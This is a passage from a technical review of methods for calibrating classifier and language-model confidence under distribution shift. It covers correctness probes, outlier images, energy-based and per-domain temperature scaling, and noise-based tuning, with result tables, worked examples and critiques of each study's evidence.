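This calibrator uses far more of the deployment data than the one for question answering. For each test set, Shao and colleagues trained it on 30,000 labelled images from that set and validated it on 2,000 more. They also proposed a version that transfers to new data. The developer first trains it on mildly rotated and shifted photographs, then refits only the temperature and the last layer of the network for each new set. These amount to 22 parameters in the network they used for ten classes. Refitting still takes 320 labelled images from the new set, plus 200 for validation.

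The results below are for a classifier of small photographs in ten classes, the CIFAR-10 collection.

| Test set | Classifier's accuracy | ECE, uncalibrated | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, extra class | ECE, extra class, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly distorted photographs | 62% | 28.2% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary photographs mixed with mostly unrelated ones | 71% | 24.3% | 14.4% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
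| Half ordinary photographs, half altered to fool the classifier | 47% | 48.9% | 34.1% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

Temperature scaling left large errors even with the same 30,000 labelled images, so a single temperature was too inflexible for these mixtures. The transferred version, with 520 labels, came close to the full one. This is good evidence for using a flexible calibrator with a modest number of labels from the deployment domain, but it does not test a calibrator that has had no labels from that domain.

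The mixed set is also easier than a real deployment because its ordinary photographs, 70% of the total, came from the classifier's training images. Overall accuracy was 71%, so separating right predictions from wrong ones was nearly the same task as separating memorised images from new ones. Even so, the transferred calibrator was worse than the uncalibrated confidence at ranking right predictions above wrong ones on this set.

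### Confidence estimators for language models

Recent studies train similar second models to assess the answers of large language models. Many use a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes before producing its output) as input and predicts whether the answer is right. Training a probe requires graded answers, so a developer again has to choose which datasets to use. Most of these studies train on one dataset and test on another. This tests how well the learned relation applies to a new dataset, but not how much adding OOD samples to an in-distribution set helps.

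*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) comes closest to the 2020 experiment. Alves and Vermeersch trained a linear probe on about 75,000 graded answers from a small language model, the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, so the probe is comparable to the SQuAD-only calibrator. They then applied the probe to six other reading datasets not used in its training.

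The probe's ranking of answers mostly carried over. Its AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, fell from 0.88 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On each of the six datasets, the probe ranked answers better than the seven other methods in the study, including the language model's own token probabilities.

Coverage fell much more. At 95% accuracy, the probe could accept 62.1% of answers on the original datasets and 20.7% on the new ones, even though Alves and Vermeersch used labels from the new datasets to reset the threshold. No other method exceeded 0.4%. The drop is partly due to harder questions, since the language model answered 65% of the new questions correctly, compared with 81% of the original ones. Alves and Vermeersch don't separate this effect from that of the weaker ranking.

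With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe accepted 94% of the correct answers on one dataset of short factual questions but 21% on a dataset of textbook questions. The study covers one small model, and the consulting company that employs both authors funded it.

Similarity between datasets matters for language models too. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes on two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Each probe worked well on the other collection, in both ranking and calibration. The probes were less well calibrated on AIME, a set of harder problems. Probes trained on logic puzzles did not transfer reliably to mathematics.

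*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model had written anything, whether its answer would be right. The probes also worked on other knowledge datasets and predicted correctness better than the confidence the models stated in words. But the benefit can be small. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on another, across three language models.

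### When raw probability works better

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results, from more than 2,000 probes trained on increasingly different data. Each probe learned from 1,800 examples, except in one test of larger training sets. The probes are scored by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of answers improves as one discards the least confident ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows scores for the most robust kind of probe, averaged over three datasets with short answers.

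| Training data for the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Nine other datasets, including some for question answering | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One dataset of medical questions | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None: the probability of the whole answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

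The method in the last row requires no training and uses only the probability the language model gave to its answer. Stacey and colleagues compared it with eleven probe methods in four OOD settings on two models. Only one probe method beat it in any of these 88 comparisons, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method also used the answer's probability.

The choice of training data had large and unexpected effects. The Llama probe trained on medical questions scored 0.46 on TriviaQA, 0.27 on the science questions of SciQ and 0.03 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. A probe trained on three summarisation datasets scored 0.33 on CoQA, so training on a different task worked better there than training on question answering. Some of these differences are noise, since scores from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 0.10 in one test with summarisation data. The datasets also differ in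 subject, answer length and difficulty, so the study can't isolate the reason.

More training data did not reliably help. The average score on a smaller group of test sets was 0.30 with the original number of summarisation examples, 0.17 with twice as many, and 0.32 with four times as many.

These findings seem to contradict the 2020 experiment, in which the calibrator beat raw probability for every pair. One difference is that Kamath and colleagues tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, while Stacey and colleagues tested on one dataset at a time. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator had almost no advantage when all the questions came from one source.

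The inputs also differ. The random forest relied heavily on the model's probabilities, and its coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 24.6% without them, while most of the probes used only internal states. But access to the probabilities can't be the whole explanation, because one probe method also took the answer's probability as an input and still scored only 0.05 to 0.30 on Llama in the OOD settings.

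It is harder to explain why the probe of Alves and Vermeersch beat token probabilities on six new datasets. They had about 40 times as many training examples, and all six datasets shared SQuAD's format of a passage followed by a question, with the same instructions and grading rules. The shared format probably matters more, since extra data did little to help Stacey and colleagues, but neither study varied the format alone.

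### Ranking, calibration and the grader

An estimator that ranks answers well on new data may still be poorly calibrated there. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) reports that an estimator trained on TriviaQA had the best AUROC and Brier score on all four test datasets of the methods compared, but the lowest ECE on only two.

Calibration built into the language model's own training has a similar limit. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy school science questions with a method that discourages overconfidence. ECE was 1.7% on questions of the same kind and 2.5% on SciQ, where accuracy was about the same. It rose to 9.3% on harder science questions and 12.5% on common-sense questions, where accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a higher ECE on all four sets, reaching 25.4%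 on the common-sense questions.

The grading method can also change the result, especially for long answers. Stacey and colleagues trained probes on answers to biomedical questions that were graded automatically, either for factual consistency with a reference or by a language model acting as judge. A probe trained on the judge's grades scored 0.69 on new answers from the same dataset when the judge also graded those answers, but −0.08 when they were graded for factual consistency. A developer who uses graded answers from another domain therefore also adopts that grader's standard of correctness.

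Estimators with similar scores on in-distribution data can also differ widely when they are trained on another domain. On Llama, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 on short answers when trained on matching data, and one on the final layer scored 0.54. When trained on the medical questions instead, they scored 0.26 and −0.12. To choose between such probes, a developer needs graded answers from at least one more domain, kept out of the training data.

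## Tuning on images unrelated to the task

Graded answers from another domain take work to collect. Developers of image classifiers can calibrate with less work by using photographs that belong to none of the classes, which don't need labelling by hand. The method also needs no deployment images. However, the correction is learned partly from images that the model always gets wrong, and it has to work on shifted images, which the model often gets right.

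Fitting on in-distribution images alone leaves a large calibration error. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of classifiers on unfamiliar subtypes of the classes they learned, such as dog breeds that were not in the training images. For a ResNet-50, a temperature fitted on familiar subtypes lowered ECE on unfamiliar ones by 18% to 57% across four datasets. ECE on the unfamiliar subtypes was still 17.8% to 19.6% in three datasets and 8.3% in the fourth, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% on the familiar ones.

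### Unrelated images as training data

An older technique uses unrelated images to train the network itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers with a loss made of two parts:

loss = average of −log(probability of the right class) on in-distribution images + λ × average cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's probabilities on unrelated images

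The added term is smallest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. The constant λ, which was 0.5 for images, sets the term's weight.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly wanted to detect unrelated inputs, but they also measured calibration. They fitted a temperature on held-out in-distribution images, then tested on equal numbers of in-distribution and unrelated images. A measure similar to ECE, with about 100 predictions in each bin, fell from 12.6% to 5.6% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 11.3% to 6.5% for one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The test counted every prediction on the unrelated images as wrong, so these figures mostly reflect lower confidence on those images and provide little evidence about calibration on shifted ones.

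The choice of training outliers mattered in some of these experiments. Outliers made by adding noise to the training images did not help the network detect new kinds of unrelated input. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved at detection. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a detection score rose from 78.5% with ten outlier classes to 85.1% with 30, and then levelled off. Yet some very different outlier sets worked about equally well. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg books raised the detection AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%. A classifier of house numbers became better at flagging emojis after training with everyday photographs as outliers.

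Retraining can also change the network's predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that this kind of training cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%. Temperature scaling after training leaves every prediction unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Energy-based scaling

Kim and Kwon leave the trained network alone and give each input its own temperature. Their method starts from a quantity called the energy, which is computed from the logits:

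F(z) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly minus the largest logit. For logits of 4, 2 and 0 the energy is −4.14. For logits of 8, 6 and 4 it is −8.14, although softmax gives the same probabilities for both sets. The energy therefore reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

Kim and Kwon argue that training gives low energy to inputs that the network classifies correctly. The cross-entropy loss on one example equals −z_y − F(z), where z_y is the logit of the right class. Minimising the loss pushes that logit up and the others down. This effect can't establish the claim by itself, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. Their experiments support the claim better, since energy tended to rise and accuracy fell as they corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs more heavily.

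To build the calibrator, the developer runs the network on the in-distribution calibration set and on the chosen OOD set, then sorts the inputs by whether the prediction was right. All the unrelated images go into the "wrong" group, along with the in-distribution mistakes. The developer fits a Gaussian (bell curve) to the energies of each group. For a new input x, the heights of the two curves at its energy indicate how typical that energy is of right and wrong predictions. Its temperature is

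T(x) = T₀ − θ₁ × P_right(F(x)) + θ₂ × P_wrong(F(x))

Here T₀ is the ordinary temperature fitted on in-distribution data, and P_right and P_wrong are the heights of the curves. θ₁ and θ₂ are the same for all inputs, and the developer chooses them to minimise the squared difference between the calibrated probabilities and their targets, averaged over both sets. The target for an in-distribution image is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. For an unrelated image it is 0 for every class, as Roschewitz and colleagues specify in their restatement of the method.

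Suppose the energies of right and wrong predictions are normally distributed with means of −12 and −7, and both have a standard deviation of 2. Let T₀ be 1.5, θ₁ be 2 and θ₂ be 5. Each density is 0.199 at its own mean and 0.009 at the other mean. An input with energy −12 gets T = 1.5 − 0.399 + 0.044 = 1.15, and one with energy −7 gets T = 1.5 − 0.018 + 0.997 = 2.48. With two classes whose logits differ by 3 for both inputs, the confidences are 0.93 and 0.77. Ordinary temperature scaling with T = 1.5 would give both inputs a confidence of 0.88.

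The formula gives an input stranger than anything in the calibration data the in-distribution temperature. In the example, both curves are close to zero at an energy of 0, so the temperature returns to 1.50. Unrelated images can reduce this problem if their energies extend the "wrong" curve towards higher values, which in-distribution mistakes alone may not do.

### How much the unrelated images contributed

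Kim and Kwon tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They calibrated with 5,000 in-distribution images and 100 unrelated ones for CIFAR-10, 5,000 and 400 for CIFAR-100, and 12,500 and 3,500 for ImageNet. The unrelated images came from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, for the CIFAR networks, and from Textures, which Roschewitz and colleagues also used, for the ImageNet networks. The test images were clean photographs and versions with 19 types of artificial corruption, such as blur and frost, at five levels of severity.

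The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over the clean images and the five levels. The "best rival" is whichever of six other calibrators, including temperature scaling, had the lowest ECE for that network.

| Dataset and network | Temperature scaling | Best rival | Energy-based, no unrelated images | Energy-based, unrelated images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet201 | 9.30 | 5.78 | 5.44 | 4.47 |
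| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 10.59 | 7.18 | 6.53 | 5.78 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 8.57 | 5.72 | 5.40 | 4.71 |
| CIFAR-10, SE-ResNet50 | 10.17 | 8.13 | 7.53 | 6.28 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet201 | 11.21 | 7.52 | 6.91 | 5.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 12.54 | 8.23 | 10.45 | 7.35 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 13.32 | 9.69 | 10.12 | 8.74 |
| CIFAR-100, SE-ResNet101 | 15.24 | 10.17 | 10.45 | 8.95 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet201 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 4.92 |
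| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 5.57 | 5.57 | 5.57 | 5.31 |

When tuned with unrelated images, energy-based scaling had the lowest ECE for all ten networks. On the eight CIFAR networks, though, nearly three quarters of its improvement over temperature scaling came from the energy terms rather than the images. For DenseNet201 on CIFAR-10, the energy terms alone cut ECE by 3.86 points, and adding the unrelated images cut it by another 0.97.

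The unrelated images made more difference elsewhere. Without them, the method did worse than the best competing method on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks. On ImageNet, also without them, its ECE matched that of temperature scaling to two decimal places, so the whole improvement there (a small one, of 0.57 and 0.26 points) came from adding texture photographs. The method's lead was much larger on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch.

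Kim and Kwon also applied the method to three transformer networks trained on ImageNet. ECE fell from 9.53% to 7.55% on one, from 9.91% to 8.90% on another and only from 8.73% to 8.45% on the third. These comparisons are with uncalibrated confidence, so they don't show whether ordinary temperature scaling would have done as well.

Energy-based scaling barely helped to separate in-distribution images from unrelated ones. With a CIFAR-100 network and texture photographs, AUROC was 74.2% uncalibrated, 74.8% after temperature scaling and 75.0% after energy-based scaling. (Kim and Kwon tuned on SVHN when they tested on Textures, so the calibrator had not seen these images.)

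The main comparison is flawed because only the energy-based calibrator was tuned on unrelated images. The results without those images remove that advantage, but they don't show how well the other methods would do if they had it too.

### One temperature and uniform labels

Roschewitz and colleagues called the comparison unfair and gave the same images to the older calibrators. Their recipe for temperature scaling is short:

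1. Take the labelled in-distribution calibration set.
2. Add unrelated images, and give each one a target of 1/K for every one of the K classes.
3. Choose the single temperature T that minimises the cross-entropy on the combined set.

Replacing the all-zero targets in energy-based scaling with uniform targets would have no effect on the result. For an unrelated image with probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the squared error is Σp_k² against all-zero targets and Σp_k² − 1/K against uniform targets, because the probabilities add up to 1. The two errors differ by a constant, so the same θ₁ and θ₂ minimise both. Cross-entropy does need uniform targets, because all-zero targets would make the loss zero on every unrelated image.

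A two-class example shows how the added images change the temperature, T. Suppose the logit margin, the difference between the model's two logits, is 4 on every in-distribution image, and the model is right 95% of the time. Its uncalibrated confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. Fitting on in-distribution images alone sets confidence equal to accuracy, so T = 4 ÷ log 19 = 1.36.

Now add ten unrelated images for every 100 in-distribution ones, and suppose that the margin is 4 on these too. The model gives the same confidence to all 110 images, and cross-entropy is smallest when that confidence equals the average target:

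(100 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5) ÷ 110 = 0.909

This requires T = 4 ÷ log 10 = 1.74.

If the model is less confident on the unrelated images, they have less effect. With a margin of 2 on those images, the best temperature satisfies

100 × 4 × (q − 0.95) + 10 × 2 × (r − 0.5) = 0

where q is the calibrated confidence on in-distribution images and r is the calibrated confidence on unrelated ones. The solution is T = 1.50, with q = 0.935 and r = 0.79. The table adds two more cases.

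| Margin on the unrelated images | Fitted temperature | Confidence on in-distribution images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.935 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 0.909 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 0.856 |

Unrelated images with a margin of 0 have no effect, because the model gives each class a probability of one half at every temperature. The more confident the model is on the unrelated images, the further the temperature rises.

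This calculation depends on the images only through their logits, and the same is true with more classes. An unrelated image pushes the temperature up by an amount that depends on its average logit weighted by the model's probabilities, minus its plain average logit. The difference is zero when all the logits are equal and grows when one of them stands out. Two OOD sets that produce similar logits must therefore lead to similar temperatures, even if one contains house numbers and the other contains fabric and tree bark. Energy-based scaling also uses only the images' logits.

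This may explain why quite different sets can give similar results. But the explanation is deduced from the loss functions, and neither Kim and Kwon nor Roschewitz and colleagues tested it by comparing sets on which the same model had different confidence. It also concerns only the fitted temperature. Whether 1.50 or 1.74 is better for deployment depends on how overconfident the model is there.

### Eight tasks with the same textures

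Roschewitz and colleagues tested the recipe on natural shifts rather than artificial corruptions. They trained 420 models in all, for eight tasks.

| Task | Classes | What changes between calibration and the shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Living17, animals | 17 | Subtypes within each class |
| Entity30, everyday categories | 30 | Subtypes within each class |
| CameLyon, tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |
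| Chest X-rays | 2 | Hospital system, scanner, patients and share of diseased cases |
| Retina photographs | 5 | Equipment, country and share of diseased cases |
| Mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 182 | Location and how common each species is |
| DomainNet, objects | 345 | Photographs replaced by clip art, paintings, sketches and other kinds of image |

For each task they trained six kinds of network from random starting weights: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, EfficientNet, MobileNet, ViT-Base and ConvNeXt-tiny. They also fine-tuned four foundation models (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE), which other groups had trained on very large image collections, and added a fifth, BioMedCLIP, for the medical tasks. The chosen OOD set always came from Textures.

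Adding the texture photographs improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks. The calibrators that used them had the best ECE and Brier scores, regardless of the loss function used to train the network. Plain temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent across tasks, and at least as good as energy-based scaling. Some of these calibrators were noticeably worse on in-distribution images. Adding textures also did not help when Roschewitz and colleagues combined several networks into an ensemble.

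The significance test ranked every combination of training loss and calibrator within each pairing of network and task. Under shift, calibrators that used textures differed significantly from those that did not. The calibrators that used textures did not differ significantly from one another.

The evidence that textures help is strong because the pattern recurs across very different tasks. The evidence that the calibrators are equally good is weaker, because the test compares dozens of combinations at once, which makes small differences hard to detect. However, the pairings overstate the amount of independent evidence, since six of them share each task and its test images. A single temperature was enough to get the benefit, and fitting a separate one for each input brought no reliable gain.

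This seems to conflict with Kim and Kwon's ablation, in which the energy terms accounted for most of the improvement on CIFAR. Their temperature-scaling baseline was not tuned on unrelated images, so the energy terms may have supplied some of the extra reduction in confidence that tuning on textures would have given it. The tests also differ. Kim and Kwon averaged ECE over six levels of corruption, from none to severe, and a method that adapts to each input has an obvious advantage when the same calibrator is used for all six. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

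The same pattern held for classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models. Temperature scaling with textures gave the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. The fine-tuned classifiers were also better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, even when those trained from scratch used energy-based scaling. Model size does not explain the difference, because a ViT-Base network trained from scratch was worse calibrated than one of the same size that started from DINOv2's weights. Scaling with textures still improved the fine-tuned models' calibration compared with their unadjusted confidence.

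A developer who controls training can get a similar effect without unrelated images by changing the training loss. Label smoothing moves a little of each training target from the right class to all the classes, and entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading out its probabilities. Without a calibrator, networks trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks trained in the usual way. Across all tasks, their raw confidence did not differ significantly from that of any calibrator fitted with textures. This fits the idea that much of the benefit of unrelated images comes from lowering confidence in general.

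**How many images to add.** Kim and Kwon added unrelated images equal to 2%, 8% and 28% of their in-distribution calibration sets and gave no rule for choosing the number. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the proportion and found that the best one depended on the task. For most calibrators, changing the proportion from about 10% could not improve calibration on one kind of data without worsening it on the other. They then used 10% throughout, or about 660 texture photographs for Living17 and 4,300 for mammograms.

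The study evaluated the proportions partly on shifted test data, which a developer would not have. Its 10% figure is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the choice was informed by those test results. The proportion also matters in the two-class example. With a margin of 4 on all images, adding 2% unrelated images gives T = 1.44 and a confidence of 0.94, while adding 28% gives T = 2.29 and a confidence of 0.85.

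### Does it matter which unrelated images?

Kim and Kwon compared two chosen OOD sets directly. The table gives average ECE in percent, again over clean and corrupted photographs. (They attribute all the results to DenseNet201, but the ImageNet figures match those for ResNet18 in their main results.)

| Dataset | Best rival | No unrelated images | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.78 | 5.44 | 4.47 | 4.51 |
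| CIFAR-100 | 7.52 | 6.91 | 5.94 | 5.88 |
| ImageNet | 5.57 | 5.57 | 5.47 | 5.31 |

Kim and Kwon conclude that the choice of unrelated images makes no significant difference. This fits the CIFAR results, where Textures and SVHN each lowered ECE by about one point and differed by at most 0.06. On ImageNet the gap was also small, at 0.16 points, but adding unrelated images lowered ECE by only 0.26 points with Textures and 0.10 with SVHN, so SVHN gave less than half the benefit. The table gives no error bars, and a difference this size could be partly noise.

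The comparison covers two sets, one network per dataset and one kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues test a much wider range of tasks and shifts, but use only one set. Their results show that the chosen images need not resemble the task's images. Textures look more like the animal photographs in Living17 than like tissue slides or mammograms, and adding them helped in all of these cases. They also plotted the networks' internal representations of the images, and found textures close to the test images for some tasks and far from them for others. Such plots distort distances, so they are only a rough guide.

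The study varied the task but not the set of tuning images, so it doesn't show whether house numbers, cartoons or X-rays of another part of the body would have helped the mammogram classifier more or less than textures did. Neither study included a set that one would expect to fail, such as plain noise or images from a handful of near-identical scenes. The two-class example suggests that a set could fail if the model already has low confidence on its images, because they would then barely change the temperature.

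Hendrycks and colleagues found some outlier sets that failed, but they were training whole networks. A network has enough parameters to learn features specific to its outliers, such as a particular pattern of noise, without becoming less confident on other inputs. A single temperature can't do this, because it changes the model's confidence on every input. Their finding that outliers should be diverse may therefore matter less when the developer fits only a temperature, though no experiment in these studies tests this.

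The images do have to be unrelated to the task. When Shao and colleagues mixed CIFAR-100 photographs into a test of a CIFAR-10 classifier, they had to count "truck" as a correct prediction for a pickup truck. Textures and ImageNet may overlap too, since Textures has categories called "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", and ImageNet has classes for honeycombs and spider webs. The calibrator may therefore treat some correct predictions as wrong, although a few such images among 3,500 would have little effect.

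A developer can measure how much the choice of images matters for a particular model by fitting a temperature on each of several candidate sets and comparing the results. This is easy because each fit takes seconds once the logits are available. The choice hardly matters if all the sets give a temperature near 1.7, but it matters a good deal if one gives 1.5 and another 2.3.

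## Replacing one chosen set with synthetic shifts or several domains

A developer whose candidate OOD sets give temperatures of 1.5 and 2.3 can't tell from those fits which temperature suits deployment. Several methods avoid choosing one set, either by distorting the in-distribution images to create shifted data or by combining labelled data from several domains. These methods still assume something about deployment, but the assumption is broader than assuming it will resemble one dataset.

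### Adding noise to the calibration images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add random noise to the labelled in-distribution calibration images and fit an ordinary calibrator on the result. The labels need no checking, because a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The amount of noise depends on how much it hurts the model:

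1. Measure the model's accuracy on the clean images. The lowest level is 1/K, the accuracy of guessing among K classes.
2. Space ten target accuracies evenly from the lowest level to the clean accuracy.
3. For each target, search for the amount of Gaussian noise that brings the model's accuracy to it, and make a copy of the calibration set with that noise.
4. Fit the calibrator on all ten copies together.

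For a classifier with ten classes and 95% clean accuracy, the target accuracies are 10%, 19%, 29% and so on up to 95%. Average accuracy on the combined set is 52.5%, halfway between the lowest and highest targets. The method therefore fixes the difficulty of the calibration set in advance, regardless of the conditions in deployment.

Tomani and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. They rotated, sheared, shifted and zoomed the CIFAR-10 test images, and applied standard corruptions such as blur, fog and frost to the ImageNet images, each at ten strengths. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over the networks. Isotonic regression calibrates a model by fitting a non-decreasing step function from old confidence to new confidence.

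| Test images | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling, clean data | Temperature scaling, noisy data | Isotonic regression, clean data | Isotonic regression, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transformed | 22.3 | 15.9 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 11.3 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 13.9 | 4.9 |

The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that the method generalizes, because rotating a photograph is very different from adding noise to its pixels, whereas the ImageNet corruptions include several kinds of noise. Isotonic regression improved for all eleven networks, but temperature scaling did not. For one ImageNet network (VGG19), the ECE of temperature scaling rose from 4.5% to 9.3%.

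These ECE figures pool all ten strengths of a distortion, so underconfidence on mildly distorted images can cancel overconfidence on badly distorted ones. The Brier score doesn't have this problem. On ImageNet, calibrating with noisy instead of clean data barely changed the Brier score for temperature scaling (from 0.651 to 0.649) but improved it from 0.688 to 0.638 for isotonic regression.

How much tuning on noisy images harms calibration on clean images also depends on the calibrator. Temperature scaling tuned on noisy images had about as high an ECE on clean images as no calibration, and Kim and Kwon describe the method as worse than no calibration on clean data. Isotonic regression tuned on noisy images did about as well on clean images as the usual version. Tomani and colleagues suggest that one temperature is too inflexible to suit both clean and badly degraded images. If noise lowers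 the model's confidence at all, isotonic regression can leave the high confidences of clean images nearly unchanged and cut the lower ones sharply. However, it can also change predictions, and accuracy fell substantially when the calibration set was small.

Noise tuning also lowered ECE under a natural shift for every calibrator tested on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The test images came from ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

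The developer still has to choose a kind of distortion. For one CIFAR-10 network, Tomani and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with four other corruptions: speckle noise, blur, spatter and a change in colour saturation. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 10.2% with these corruptions, compared with 5.3% with Gaussian noise and 15.8% with clean data. The four corruptions may have lowered accuracy less than Gaussian noise did, so the kind of distortion may not explain the whole gap. The method also assumes that answers at a given confidence are right about as often in deployment as on the distorted images.

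### Filtering out fine detail during training

In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distort images while training the network itself. They argue that shifts mostly alter fine texture, and that networks become overconfident by relying on it. In each pass through the training data, they remove fine detail from a random 5% of the images with a filter that works like heavy JPEG compression. The filter divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds most of the fine ones to zero.

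Filtering alone damages calibration on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it left an ECE of 11.5%. The method therefore computes two gradients at each training step, one for the main loss on all the images and one for a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered images. When following the main gradient would increase the calibration loss, the method removes the part that conflicts:

g = g_main − (g_main · g_cal ÷ |g_cal|²) × g_cal

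If the main gradient is (3, −1) and the calibration gradient is (0, 1), their dot product is −1, so they conflict, and the update uses (3, 0) instead of the main gradient. To a first approximation, this step leaves the calibration loss unchanged. With this correction, ECE was 0.65% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 6.8% on corrupted ones, where filtering alone gave 9.8%.

On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, ECE at the unseen hospital fell from 12.2% with ordinary training to 2.4% with the full method. Most of that improvement came from the method's loss function, dual focal loss, which penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence and gave 2.7% on its own. A separate ablation on the same data reports 1.1% for the full method. The two results for the full method therefore differ by 1.3 percentage points, more than the 0.3 points that filtering appears to add.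 Across three transformer networks, the full method had a lower ECE than dual focal loss alone on two and a higher ECE on the third.

The method needs no data from deployment, but it relies on the assumption about texture. Office-Home contains the same kinds of object in photographs, product images, clip art and paintings, and these styles differ in much more than fine detail. When the researchers trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth, ECE was 20.4% with the full method and 22.9% with dual focal loss alone.

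### A temperature for each domain

If the developer can label real data from several domains, that data can replace guesses about which distortions matter. Fitting one temperature to the pooled data is not enough, because overconfidence in some domains can cancel underconfidence in others. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) fitted one temperature to 76 pooled versions of ImageNet, one clean and the rest corrupted. Calibration was good on the pooled data but much worse on individual versions.

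Their method predicts a temperature for each input:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature T_k on the labelled data of each domain k.
2. Run the network on every calibration input and record its features, the numbers in the last layer before the logits. Label each input with its domain's temperature, and fit a linear regression from features to temperature.
3. For a new input, compute the features, predict the temperature and divide the logits by it.

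Suppose one feature measures haze. Clear photographs have a value of 0 and a best temperature of 1, and foggy ones have a value of 1 and a best temperature of 3. The regression is T = 1 + 2 × haze, so a misty photograph with a value of 0.5 gets T = 2. With two classes and a logit margin of 4, confidence is 0.98 on the clear photograph, 0.88 on the misty one and 0.79 on the foggy one. The method doesn't require a domain label for new inputs. But linear extrapolation can go wrong. For example, a haze value of −0.5 would give a temperature of zero.

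Yu and colleagues tested the method on domains they had not used for calibration. The table gives ECE in percent for a ResNet-50, calculated separately for each unseen domain and then averaged.

| Data | Known domains | Unseen domains | Uncalibrated | One temperature from pooled data | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet | 31 | 45 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Microscope images of cells, by experiment | 4 | 14 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
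| Photographs of landmarks, by client in a network | 30 | 14 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

Both calibrators used the same labelled data, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the regression. Predicting the temperature gave the lowest average ECE for all ten combinations of network and dataset, though the gain was tiny for some (3.86% against 4.01% for a transformer on ImageNet). It helped most in domains where a single temperature failed badly, and was slightly worse in a minority of domains.

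The ImageNet test is easier than it looks because the unseen domains were the same corruptions as the known ones, only at intermediate severities. The known domains were the clean images and every corruption at its mildest and most severe levels. The cell images are a harder test, and the large improvement there came from only four known experiments. For the landmarks, some domains may have had only a few hundred photographs spread over 20 bins, so even a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of several points.

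Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. They measure a calibrator's error in a domain by its average distance from the best calibrator for that domain. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the calibration set grows:

error in the new domain ≤ weighted average error in the known domains + ½ × distance + λ

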